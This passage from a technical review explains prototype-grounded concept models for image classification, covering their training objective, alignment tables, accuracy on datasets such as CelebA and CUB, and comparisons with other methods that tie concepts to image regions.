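The concept decoder is a small network that takes a prototype's list and returns a probability for each concept. These probabilities belong to the prototype and stay the same for every photograph. The model predicts a concept for a new part by averaging the prototypes' probabilities, weighted by the selection probabilities. Suppose there are three prototypes and the concept is "red":

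| Prototype | Selection probability | Probability of "red" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.86 |

The total is above one half, so the model switches "red" on. If the selector had given 0.4 to the first prototype and 0.6 to the second, the total would have been 0.41 and "red" would have stayed off.

The task predictor receives only these yes-or-no values for all the parts, not the 0.86. In the experiments, it was a small neural network for both the PGCM and the CBM, so users could read the concepts that went into an answer but not the rule that combined them. The design also allows a linear layer instead, which would make the rule readable too.

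### What training rewards

Training also involves an image decoder, a network f_image that turns a prototype's list of numbers back into a picture, μ_j = f_image(e_j). The model treats an image part as one of these pictures with random noise of fixed strength σ added to every pixel. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a part x_i given prototype j is then

−‖x_i − μ_j‖² / (2σ²),

which is the sum of the squared pixel differences with a minus sign and a scale factor. A picture that closely resembles the part makes the part probable.

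The training data contain the image parts, the concept labels and the answers, but not which prototype each part belongs to. To calculate how probable the data are, one would have to add up the probabilities for every possible assignment of parts to prototypes. Colamonaco and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that can't exceed the logarithm of that total, called the evidence lower bound:

log p(x, c, y) ≥ log p(y | c) + Σ_i E_q[log p(c_i | s_i)] + Σ_i E_q[log p(x_i | s_i)] − Σ_i KL(q(s_i | x_i) ‖ p(s_i)).

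Here x stands for the image parts, c for their labelled concepts, y for the answer, and s_i for the index of the prototype assigned to part i. E_q is an average over the prototypes, weighted by the selection probabilities. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

The task term, log p(y | c), rewards the task predictor for giving the right answer a high probability. The formula uses the labelled concepts, as in independent training, so errors on the task don't change what the concepts mean. The experiments seem to have used a different setup. To make the models respond better to later corrections, the researchers replaced each predicted concept with its true value 20% of the time during training, which implies that the task predictor used predicted concepts the rest of the time.

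The concept term, E_q[log p(c_i | s_i)], rewards the selector for matching a part with prototypes whose concepts agree with the part's labels. It penalizes wrong matches more than the logarithm of the final prediction would. If the part in the example above is red, the model's prediction of 0.86 has a logarithm of −0.15. The concept term instead averages the logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, which gives −0.35. Most of that penalty comes from the 0.1 weight on the wrong prototype, so training pushes the selector to reduce that weight.

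The reconstruction term, E_q[log p(x_i | s_i)], uses squared pixel differences in the same way. It makes the pictures more like the training data and trains the selector to choose pictures that look like the part. ProtoPNet has no such term, and no concept labels to separate two parts that look alike but mean different things.

The last term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the selector's probabilities with a fixed prior p(s_i) that gives every prototype the same probability. The divergence is 0.77 for the selection of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and it would be zero if each prototype had a probability of one third. This term therefore works against the other two and keeps the selector from settling on a few prototypes early in training and never trying the rest.

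In practice, Colamonaco and colleagues weight the reconstruction and selection terms to balance them against the others. They also give more weight to positive labels of rare concepts, and do the same for the models they compare with. The weighted sum is no longer a strict lower bound on the log-probability, though it still works as a training objective.

### Two safeguards for the pictures

A prototype's list of numbers could contain information that its picture doesn't show. The concept decoder might then assign "brown hair" to a prototype because of something in the numbers that no viewer could find. To prevent this, the model decodes each list into a picture and encodes the picture again:

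e′_j = f_enc(f_image(e_j)).

The selector and the concept decoder use only e′_j, both during and after training, so information that the picture doesn't show can't influence a prediction. But the picture may contain information that people don't notice, such as a faint pattern of pixels, which could still affect e′_j and the prediction. Raman and colleagues found such patterns for a CBM, so this is plausible.

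The other safeguard is projection, which replaces each prototype with the image of a real training part halfway through training. The software chooses the part whose encoding has the highest dot product with the prototype. Users then see real hair, noses and digits instead of the blurry or unnatural pictures that a decoder can produce. Projection also makes hidden patterns much less likely, since nobody optimised the real images to carry them. The pictures then stay fixed while the rest of the model keeps training. The concepts assigned to them can still change, so an earlier table may not match the finished model's.

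Projection links a prototype's numbers to its picture more closely in a prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) than in ProtoPNet. A PGCM prototype is the encoding of exactly the image the user sees. A ProtoPNet prototype comes from one cell of a feature map, and the numbers in that cell can depend on pixels outside the rectangle shown to the user.

### Reading the alignment table

The concept alignment table lists every prototype with its picture and its concepts. These are some of the rows that Colamonaco and colleagues print from their trained models:

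| Dataset | What the picture shows | Concepts assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair | Bangs, blond hair, wavy hair |
| CelebA | Skin of a face | Heavy makeup, no beard, pale skin |
| CelebA | Nose | Big nose, pointy nose |
| ColorMNIST+ | Handwritten digit | Digit is 4 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Rendered object | Small, cyan, sphere, metal |

A user checks whether the concepts listed in each row are visible in its picture. In their conference slides, Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a big blue rubber cylinder whose row lists "red". The mistake is obvious, and the user can relabel or remove the row.

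The table can also be read by concept. If only prototypes 1 and 2 have the concept "red", then the paper defines its meaning as

"red" is active ⇔ (looks like prototype 1) or (looks like prototype 2).

Colamonaco and colleagues compare this with the logician Alfred Tarski's account of meaning, in which an explicit correspondence links symbols to the things they refer to. A CBM defines "red" only as whatever its concept predictor computes, whereas a PGCM lets someone point to the red things that the word stands for.

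The equivalence holds as long as the selector gives nearly all its probability to one prototype and the concept probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It can fail when the selection is spread over several prototypes. Suppose a part gets a selection probability of 0.4 for a blue prototype and 0.2 for each of three red ones. The probability of "red" is then 0.6, so the model switches the concept on even though the part most resembles the blue prototype. A reader would not expect this from the table. The selection term in the training objective makes such spreading more likely, while the concept term works against it. Users could judge how far to rely on the "or" reading from the share of predictions in which one prototype gets, say, at least 95% of the probability, which would be easy to compute.

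### A correct table and a wrong prediction

The table shows which concepts each prototype has, but not why the selector finds a new part similar to a prototype. Suppose a prototype shows long, wavy, blond hair and its row correctly lists "blond" and "wavy". If the encoder responds mainly to the outline of the hair, a photograph of long, wavy, brown hair will match this prototype, and the model will predict "blond". A user who checked every row would find no errors, but the concept "blond" would still be misaligned, because the shape of the hair activates it rather than the colour.

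This is the main limit on the claim of verifiability, and the CelebA results suggest that it matters in practice. Colamonaco and colleagues write that the concepts are clearly recognisable in the prototypes' pictures. Yet the model's concept accuracy on CelebA is 78.5%, where guessing would give 50%. (This is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images that have the concept and on those that don't.) If the rows are mostly right, many of the errors must arise when the model matches new parts with them. Some probably come from unreliable labels, since CelebA's annotators had to make subjective judgements, such as what counts as a big nose.

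For a single photograph, the PGCM can show each part beside the prototype it matched, so a user would notice the brown hair next to the blond. This is more informative than a heat map, but it still explains only one prediction at a time. Learning how the selector behaves in general would take many such comparisons, or a test that changes only one property, such as hair colour. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of test on a different kind of concept model in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They generate versions of an image in which a concept is stronger or weaker and mark the pixels that change.

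The same caution applies to conclusions about which features don't affect a concept. Colamonaco and colleagues infer from the prototypes that hairstyle doesn't matter for "brown hair", and that colour and position don't matter for "digit is 3". Prototypes that share a concept and differ in everything else support this inference but can't confirm it, because the model might still do worse on a combination of features that none of them shows.

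A dot product grows with the size of the numbers in both lists, so the prototype with the highest dot product needn't be the closest one. For example, a part encoded as (1, 1) has a dot product of 2 with an identical prototype and 6 with a prototype at (3, 3), so the softmax would give the identical one less than 2% of the probability. The formula allows such mismatches, though training discourages them when they lead to wrong concepts or poor reconstructions.

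### No threshold for "similar enough"

Colamonaco and colleagues explain that a concept is true only if some part of the image is "similar enough" to one of its prototypes. The softmax contains no such test and always distributes a total probability of 1 among the prototypes, however poorly they match.

The probabilities a PGCM gives to prototypes depend only on the differences between a part's similarity scores. If a part's similarities to three prototypes are 5, 1 and 0, the first prototype gets about 98% of the probability, and it gets the same share if the similarities are −5, −9 and −10. A PGCM trained on cubes, spheres and cylinders would therefore assign a teapot to one of these shapes, possibly with great confidence, and copy that shape's concepts to the teapot. In ProtoPNet, a poor match gets a score near zero, so a reader can see that nothing in the picture matched well.

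The PGCM for CLEVR-Hans3 uses a fixed number of parts, but some scenes contain fewer objects. For the leftover parts, the selector chooses an empty prototype, which is a plain black image. This works because the training data included empty parts and a prototype came to represent them. The empty prototype does not protect against unfamiliar kinds of objects.

A developer could add a threshold so that the model predicts no concepts when the highest similarity is too low. Dot products have no natural scale for setting this threshold. The version of the PGCM for the bird dataset (CUB) instead uses cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a threshold would be easier to choose there.

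### What changes for the birds

The first version of the paper covered faces, digits and rendered objects. A later version adds CUB, but the design for that dataset lacks some of the features that make the table informative.

Most importantly, the model treats the whole photograph as a single part. It no longer blacks anything out, so the encoder receives the sea, the branch and every part of the bird together. Each prototype is a photograph of a bird with a long list of concepts. A reader can check that the bird has a black tail, but not whether the tail contributed to the match. A reader of such a table might never notice the black-back detector from the earlier example, because all its prototypes for "black tail" would show birds with black tails, as long as none came from the rare birds whose tail and back differ.

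The CUB model also reconstructs embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers that an image network, here ResNet18, computes from a photograph. The image decoder therefore outputs an embedding, which can't be viewed as an image, so decoding and re-encoding a prototype can't guarantee that its information is visible in a picture. A prototype gets a picture only when projection replaces it with a training photograph.

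These changes were probably needed to make the method work on detailed photographs, where it is difficult to generate a realistic bird from a short list of numbers. But the changes also mean that the CUB results provide little evidence about the model described at the start, in which separate parts have separate prototypes. The evidence for that model comes from CelebA and two datasets of artificial images.

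### Accuracy before any correction

Colamonaco and colleagues compare the PGCM with an ordinary deep network, a CBM and two models that pass extra information to the task predictor alongside the concepts. The concept residual model (CRM) adds a list of unnamed numbers. The concept-based memory reasoner (CMR) chooses a logical rule from a learned collection and applies it to the concepts. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with balanced accuracy for the concepts and ordinary accuracy for the task:

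| Model | ColorMNIST+ concepts | ColorMNIST+ task | CelebA concepts | CelebA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | – | 99.2 | – | 84.7 |
| CBM | 99.2 | 99.6 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| CRM | 99.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| CMR | 99.0 | 99.2 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| PGCM | 99.2 | 99.7 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

On the digits, all the models are close to perfect, and the differences between them are not meaningful. On the CelebA faces, the PGCM's concept accuracy is 2.8 percentage points lower than the CBM's, and its task accuracy is 1.0 point lower. These gaps are small, but larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points for either model. In a summary for general readers, Colamonaco and colleagues write that the PGCM brings transparency "without sacrificing" accuracy, which slightly overstates the CelebA results.

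They attribute the lower task accuracy to the lower concept accuracy. The other two concept models, the CRM and CMR, are worse than the PGCM at predicting concepts but better at the task. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because both models can use the extra information to make up for wrong concepts, which a PGCM can't do.

On CUB, the PGCM reached 90.0% accuracy on concepts and 63.4% on the task, against 89.9% and 63.6% for the CBM. The slides by Colamonaco and colleagues give the PGCM's concept accuracy as 90.7%, but the two models are about equal with either figure. Their task accuracy is low, though. The bird CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained six years earlier identified the right species in roughly 76% to 80% of photographs. Matching a weak CBM doesn't show that a strong one could use prototypes without losing accuracy.

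Colamonaco and colleagues give no results for other models on CLEVR-Hans3, so that dataset illustrates an alignment table but can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one.

### How many prototypes are enough?

Developers choose the number of prototypes in advance. Colamonaco and colleagues used 30 for ColorMNIST+, 100 for CLEVR-Hans3, 120 for CelebA and 350 for CUB. In their tests on CLEVR-Hans3, using more prototypes improved both concept accuracy and task accuracy. They describe this as a trade-off, since a longer table takes more effort to read.

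Each prototype has one fixed list of concepts, so the model needs a separate prototype for every combination of concepts that a part can have. ColorMNIST+ has ten digits in three colours, which makes 30 kinds of part, the same as the number of prototypes. Ten prototypes would be enough for the concepts, since colour isn't one of them, but a picture of a red 3 would be a poor reconstruction of a blue one. Objects in CLEVR images come in three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials. That makes 96 combinations, or 97 with the empty prototype, and the best result came with 100.

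For the faces, 120 prototypes were probably too few. The paper's examples include seven hair concepts: black, blond and brown hair, straight and wavy hair, bangs, and a receding hairline. If a person has at most one of the colours and one of the textures, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible combinations for hair alone, but 120 prototypes divided equally among four regions would give only 30 per region. The model can produce some of the missing combinations by averaging several prototypes, but not all, which may partly explain why it predicts concepts less accurately than the CBM.

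Dividing the image into parts keeps the table small. If each of the four regions of a face had ten types, 40 prototypes would cover them separately, while a model that stored whole faces would need up to 10,000 to cover every combination. In CUB, each prototype is a whole photograph, and the species labels limit the number instead. If the PGCM was trained on the usual species-wide concepts, there are at most 200 different lists, and 350 prototypes are enough to give most species one or two photographs each. The PGCM could therefore also take the shortcut of recognising the species and copying its list.

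No one has measured how the length of the table affects readers, and Colamonaco and colleagues asked no participants to read any of the tables. With 112 concepts, a table of 350 birds contains 39,200 entries, and reading only the active concepts would still take a long time. The list of concepts is still shorter than the list of 2,000 prototypes in a standard ProtoPNet for the same birds. A simple experiment would be to plant wrong rows and count how many of them people find.

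### Segmentation and an outside test

The PGCM depends on how well the segmentation network separates the parts of an image. If the network cuts off half of someone's fringe, the prototypes can't restore it. A concept must also be visible within one part, which excludes relations between parts, such as a bill longer than the head. The encoder doesn't receive the pixels outside a part, but the segmentation network uses the whole image, and the outline itself carries some information. For example, the edge of the hair region traces the shape of the face.

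Colamonaco and colleagues consider segmenting images comparable in effort to labelling concepts, and think the goal of alignment justifies it. The effort depends on the data. CelebA has a version with ready-made masks, and in ColorMNIST+ the position of each digit is known. For CLEVR-Hans3, they used the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, without further training, but had to give it a box around each object.

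Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing method, ran the only outside test so far. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, they adapted the PGCM and eleven other concept models to the same image network, CLIP ViT-L/14, and tested them on six datasets with annotated regions. They left the PGCM out of the comparisons on two further datasets, of flowers and food, which have no such regions. They could have run it with the whole photograph as one part, as in the original CUB experiment, but that would have removed the localised prototypes.

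They also tested whether a concept depends on the right region. They replaced that region with a uniform colour, measured how far the concept's score fell, and compared this with the drop from removing areas of about the same size elsewhere on the same object. The table gives the share of cases in which removing the right region lowered the score more. A model that ignored location would get about 50%. The comparison model, the concept embedding model (CEM), is a CBM that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number.

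| Dataset | Task accuracy, sequential CBM | Task accuracy, PGCM | Right region matters more, CEM | Right region matters more, PGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 82.8 | 77.2 | 51.3 | 64.6 |
| Animals and vehicles (Pascal-Part) | 93.0 | 87.6 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Building facades (MonuMAI) | 81.4 | 88.5 | 69.3 | 85.1 |
| Computer-drawn birds (FunnyBirds) | 64.1 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 88.2 |
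| Photographs of birds (CUB) | 79.7 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 83.7 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 35.5 | 38.6 | 53.8 | 92.1 |

The PGCM was more accurate than the sequential CBM on three datasets and less accurate on the other three. The CelebA figures are low because the task was to choose among 96 combinations of attributes. The largest loss was on CUB. A linear classifier applied directly to the image network's features reached 84.4% there, more than 18 points above the PGCM. Colamonaco and colleagues had found almost no gap on the same dataset, but with a much weaker CBM. Some of the loss may be because the developers of a rival method have less reason to tune the PGCM carefully. Still, the result suggests that a fixed set of prototypes limits accuracy more as the underlying network improves.

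The removal test supports the idea behind the PGCM. On all six datasets, the PGCM's concepts depended more selectively on the right region than the CEM's did, and by a wide margin on faces. This is expected because the PGCM blacks out the rest of the image, but the alignment table couldn't have shown it because the table doesn't measure how the model handles new photographs. The advantage was smallest for the computer-drawn birds, where the CEM already did well. The PGCM's own score was lowest for the everyday objects, which have 133 named parts.

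Yan and colleagues also used the saliency score of Huang and colleagues, which measures how often a heat map peaks near the right body part. On this score, the PGCM did worse than the sequential CBM on all six datasets. With a different image network, however, the PGCM did better on CUB, scoring 53.5% against 38.2% for the sequential CBM. The removal test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a heat map.

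## What other methods tie concepts to parts of an image?

A prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) ties a concept to one part of a photograph by blacking out the rest. Several other methods leave the photograph whole and train the network to predict each named concept from the right part of it. Others cut photographs into pieces, group the pieces that look alike, and name the groups afterwards or not at all.

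### Predicting named concepts from local patches

Huang and colleagues suspected that average pooling causes concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to use the wrong image regions. A standard CBM averages all the cells of its feature map into one list of numbers and predicts the concepts from that list. This mixes information about the tail and the back, so the prediction for "black tail" can draw on both.

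Their own model, which later papers call ProtoCBM, replaces the average with 2,000 part prototypes and compares them with the feature map as ProtoPNet does. One layer computes the concepts from the similarity scores, and another computes the species from the concepts. To show where in the image a concept comes from, the researchers average the similarity maps of the ten prototypes that contribute most to it.

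Training uses the ordinary concept and species labels, and nobody has to mark body parts in the photographs. Three additional losses improve the localisation:

- Cross-layer alignment addresses the problem that a cell deep in the network may not describe the pixels at the same position. The loss compares how similar each pair of cells is in the last layer and in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels, and penalises differences.
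- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and penalises the network if its feature map doesn't change in the same way.
- Prediction alignment uses a list of which concepts belong to the same body part. It pulls the maps for "black tail" and "striped tail" together and pushes them away from the maps for other parts.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on bird photographs with eight networks. The results below are percentages averaged over the eight. Their trustworthiness score measures how often a concept's map peaks near the right body part. The post-hoc CBM adds concepts to an already trained network.

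| Model | Trustworthiness score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | – | 81.5 |
| Standard CBM | 18.9 | 79.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 29.7 | 79.8 |
| ProtoCBM, no additional losses | 40.7 | 81.2 |
| With cross-layer alignment | 45.2 | 81.0 |
| With prediction alignment as well | 55.2 | 81.1 |
| With all three losses | 59.1 | 81.5 |

The prototypes alone more than double the standard CBM's score, and the full model is as accurate as a network without concepts. But the score was much lower for the three transformers (42.4% to 47.2%) than for the five convolutional networks (62.8% to 70.5%), probably because a transformer exchanges information between all patches of the image.

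The comparison with earlier models isn't entirely fair, because ProtoCBM's maps come from its own prototypes while the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM++, a separate saliency method. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of concept models, found that the choice of saliency method changes localisation scores and sometimes the ranking of the models. Huang and colleagues also blanked out the relevant body parts, and ProtoCBM's concept accuracy fell sharply. This is better evidence than the maps, but the test compared ProtoCBM with and without the three losses, so it supports the losses more than the prototypes.

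Prediction alignment is also limited because its loss accounts for which concepts share a body part but not where that part is. If the model located every tail concept on the back and every back concept on the tail, the loss would stay the same. Only the concept labels can prevent this swap, and they do little when black tails and black backs nearly always occur together.

### Taking the locations from a vision-language model

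*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem without human concept labels. The language model GPT-4o generates a list of concepts, each made of an attribute and a part, such as "black beak". CLIP, a vision-language model, then scores how well each concept fits each square patch of a photograph.

The model has one prototype per concept. For each patch of a bird photograph, training selects the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores and weights each concept's prototype by its similarity to the patch. An auxiliary classifier predicts the species from the weighted prototypes, averaged over all patches. This encourages prototypes to resemble parts of the bird that help identify the species, while the CLIP scores keep the "black beak" prototype, for example, from matching the wing.

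A localisation loss then transfers this knowledge to the concept predictor. For each concept, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over the patches, one showing how much each patch influences the concept's score and the other how similar each patch is to the concept's prototype. The prototypes only guide training, and the finished model still predicts its concepts from an average of the whole feature map, as a standard CBM does.

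Jeon and colleagues compared their model with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which takes its concept labels from an object detector. These are the results for birds, in per cent:

| Measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Highlighted area contains the marked point on the part | 65.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 |
| Share of the part's box that is highlighted | 37.6 | 30.6 | 51.2 |
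| Overlap of box and highlighted area, divided by their combined area | 28.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Concept score that remains after blanking out the box | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |

The gains were larger for cars, where the highlighted area contained the right point for 71.6% of concepts, compared with 38.3% for the label-free CBM. For skin diseases, the label-free CBM did slightly better on this measure (86.6% against 84.6%).

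Part of the improvement for birds seems to come from highlighting more of the picture. The highlighted share of the box rose by more than a third, but the overlap score, which penalises excess area, hardly changed. If we treat the averages as one typical photograph, the highlighted area grew from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the area of the box. A larger highlighted area is more likely to contain the right point by chance.

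The last row of the table avoids this problem, and the locality-aware model does better on every dataset in that row, but the effect is modest. The reported ratio and difference imply that the score for a typical bird concept fell from about 0.85 to 0.68 after the researchers blanked out its body part, so the model would usually still predict a black beak with the beak gone.

The researchers also checked the prototypes themselves. For most of them, the most similar place in a photograph lay inside the correct box. In a second check, the researchers took the patch around a marked body part and found the ten prototypes most similar to it. For birds, at least one of the ten named the right part in 66.5% of cases. But the bird concepts cover only twelve parts, so if they were spread evenly, ten prototypes chosen at random would include a match 58% of the time. The 66.5% figure also leaves out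 some correct matches, because a concept such as "solid orange feather" doesn't name the part. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP isn't designed to identify fine details.

Language can also guide the prototypes of an ordinary part-prototype network. *Align2Concept* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aligns visual prototypes with concepts expressed in text, and *PRISM* uses text descriptions to find the image regions from which each class's prototypes should come.

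### Training on marked regions

More precise concept labels don't seem to be enough to make a model use the right region. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested whether a bird model's concept maps distinguish a body part from its neighbours. A model trained on species-wide labels scored 0.519, which is close to chance, and labels for each photograph raised the score only to 0.569. The more direct approach is to give the model the locations of the body parts during training.

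Yan and colleagues do this in their evidence-aligned CBM (EA-CBM). Each concept c has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and the model computes the evidence for the concept at every patch p:

e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c,

where F(p) is the list of numbers that describes the patch. The concept's score is the average of e_c(p) over the 256 patches, so a reader can see exactly how much each patch contributed. Three losses then use masks that mark the relevant body part:

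- The matching loss averages the features inside the mask and rewards the model if they fit the weights of the right concept better than those of the other concepts.
- The grounding loss rewards positive evidence inside the mask and penalises it outside. Both areas count equally, so a small beak has as much influence as the rest of the picture.
- The perturbation loss blurs the marked part and, separately, other parts of similar size on the same object. It rewards the model if the concept's score falls more when the marked part is blurred.

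The third loss matters because the number for a patch near the tail may contain information from elsewhere in the image. A map can then peak in the right place even though the evidence comes from another part of the bird.

On all six datasets with marked regions, EA-CBM had a higher trustworthiness score than the twelve other concept models, including the PGCM, and led the best of them by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. When only 5% of the training images had concept labels and masks, it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's. These scores show that the training generalises to new photographs, but they aren't an independent check of alignment, because this model's usual Grad-CAM heat map is the positive part of the evidence from the image features, which the grounding loss directly fits to the masks.

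Even fewer annotations may be enough. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird attribute to one body part in advance and trains the model to find the parts. Marking the parts in well under 1% of the training photographs gave about three-quarters of the pointing accuracy of marking them all. The model identified species nearly as accurately whether all, few or none of the photographs were marked.

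### Finding the pieces first

The methods so far start from a list of concepts. Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, start from the photographs. A segmentation or detection network cuts out regions from about 50 training images per class, and CLIP converts each cut-out into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the lists into 2,048 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a concept. For a new photograph x, the value of concept j is

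a_j = f(x) · c_j / ‖c_j‖²,

where f(x) is CLIP's list for the photograph and c_j is the centre of the group. A linear layer with few non-zero weights computes the answer from these values.

The last step is to name the concepts, using CLIP to find the closest match to each centre in a list of common English words. The names can be odd. One concept for a photograph of ice hockey was named "thirds", which Prasse and colleagues connect to the game's three periods. They advise readers to trust the picture more than the word.

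With a large version of CLIP, DCBM identified between 81.3% and 82.4% of the birds correctly, depending on which network cut out the regions. A label-free CBM reached 80.1%, and a linear classifier that used CLIP's features directly, without concepts, reached 85.7%. On ImageNet, DCBM was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the linear classifier.

A reader can look at the cut-outs in each group before using the model, so DCBM offers much of what an alignment table does. But the concept values for a new photograph come from CLIP's summary of the whole image, not from cut-outs of it. In one example, "stethoscope" was the second most important concept for a photograph of an ambulance, although none was visible, because CLIP places stethoscopes and ambulances close together as related in meaning.

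Prasse and colleagues tested localisation by putting a test photograph in a two-by-two grid with three others and measuring how much of the heat map fell on the test photograph. The share was 65.2% for photographs of places but only 34.0% for birds, compared with 25% by chance. Different species share features such as beak shape, so some of the heat map should fall on the other birds. Even so, the test measures only whether the heat map falls on the right photograph, not whether it falls on the right body part.

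*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the part-prototypical concept mining network (PCMNet), which learns the parts using only class labels. The network assigns every cell of the feature map to one of a few parts or to the background. A loss keeps each part's features close to a shared prototype and the prototypes far from one another. A clustering algorithm then divides each part into groups within each class. An earlier version by Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) has 2,954 groups for the birds, or about 15 per species.

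That version classified 84.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 81.5% for ProtoPNet. Removing the most important concept reduced PCMNet's accuracy by 55 points, but ProtoPNet's by only 9. The researchers call this faithfulness, because the drop shows that the displayed concept influenced the answer. The drop doesn't show what the concept means, and the groups have no names that a test could check. The classifier also receives features from outside the parts, so the concepts don't account for the whole decision.

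*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) ties concepts to whole objects. A detector finds the objects in a photograph, and a CLIP-based method describes each object and the full scene with words from a fixed vocabulary. The model combines these descriptions and passes them to a linear layer. On a dataset where the answer depends on combinations of objects, such as a pair of pets, the model reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary CBM, which describes only the full scene. Allowing the ordinary CBM to use as many concepts as the new model raised its accuracy only to 60.0%, so most of the gain came from the objects themselves. However, the detector had been trained on the image collection from which the dataset was built. With a general-purpose segmentation network instead, accuracy was 62.4%.

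If the model adds up the descriptions of the objects or takes their maximum, a user may no longer be able to tell which object "red" describes. Keeping a separate list for each object preserves that link but generally lowers accuracy. Steinmann and colleagues don't measure localisation, and they state that working with objects doesn't prevent shortcuts.

### Using labelled examples to prevent shortcuts

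*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches correct answers through wrong concepts. In its neurosymbolic models, a neural network recognises the concepts and fixed logical rules derive the answer.

In one method, a person chooses a few labelled examples of each concept, and the prototype is the average of their embeddings. The probability that a new input shows a concept falls with the squared distance between the input's embedding and the concept's prototype. Training adjusts the network so that the rules give the right answers and inputs stay close to the examples they resemble.

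Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that the correction from the rules is weighted by how likely each concept already is. In their example, the model is given a picture of a dog and the rules that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. The error signal has a size of about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". An ordinary network would receive a signal of about 1.0 for all four, so the rules could push it towards any concept that gives the right answer.

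One labelled example per concept raised the F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on a handwritten digit task and from 25% to 94% on a geometric shape task. These are the largest gains in concept accuracy of any method in this section, but the models started with almost no information about the concepts. The proof that fewer shortcuts are possible assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype, which is plausible for digits but less so for "hooked beak". The method also does not locate a concept within a photograph.

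### Does verification require pictures?

Colamonaco et al. argue that the methods of Huang et al., Jeon et al. and Wang et al. lack explicit images of their prototypes, "which makes it impossible to verify concept alignment". They are right that location alone is not enough. Suppose nearly all hook-beaked birds in a dataset have yellow beaks. A network that responds to yellow beaks would have a perfect localisation score for "hooked beak", and its heat maps would look right on every photograph. Pictures of the prototypes might reveal the mistake if one showed a straight yellow beak.

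But "impossible" is too strong, because the prototypes of Huang and colleagues and of Jeon and colleagues have the same form as the features of image patches. Developers could search the training photographs for the closest patches and show those, much as ProtoPNet does. Like ProtoPNet's, these pictures would be less reliable than a PGCM's.

People can also verify a concept by changing photographs and measuring how the prediction responds. Even a PGCM with a correct table needs such tests. Recolouring the beaks would expose the yellow-beak detector without any prototype pictures. *CBM-Bench* includes a similar test, using images in which one of a bird's attributes is replaced with another. The models generally failed to detect the new attribute or the absence of the old one.

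The advantages of localisation methods are therefore mainly practical. Their tests can cover thousands of photographs without anyone reading a table, and would catch a "black tail" concept that responds to the bird's back. The models can also use the full capacity of a modern network, while the PGCM lost a lot of accuracy on birds when Yan and colleagues gave it a stronger network. Their main disadvantage is that fixing a fault usually requires the developer to collect more annotations and retrain, whereas a PGCM's user can correct or delete a row.

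The table compares the methods on these points. An edit here means a lasting change to the model, not the correction of a concept for a single image.

| Method | Source of the names | Is location supervised? | Evidence a person can view | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoCBM, Huang and colleagues | Human labels | No, but concepts are grouped by body part | Heat maps for one prediction | None tested |
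| Locality-aware CBM, Jeon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Indirectly, through CLIP | Heat maps for one prediction | None tested |
| EA-CBM, Yan and colleagues | Concept labels in the dataset | Yes, with masks, boxes or part positions | Evidence maps for one prediction | None tested |
| DCBM, Prasse and colleagues | CLIP, after clustering | No | Groups of cut-outs for the whole model | Removing concepts with a text prompt before training the final layer |
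| PCMNet, Alehdaghi and colleagues | Nobody | No | Training examples for the whole model | None tested |
| Object-centric CBM, Steinmann and colleagues | Fixed vocabulary, matched by CLIP | No, a pretrained detector finds the objects | Objects and their concepts for one prediction | None tested |
| Prototypical neurosymbolic model, Andolfi and Giunchiglia | People who label the examples | No | Labelled examples for the whole model | Possible by changing the examples, but not tested |
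| PGCM, Colamonaco and colleagues | Human labels | With masks for faces and digits, not for birds | Prototype pictures for the whole model | Relabelling, removing or adding prototypes |

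## Do people and the model see the same thing in a prototype?

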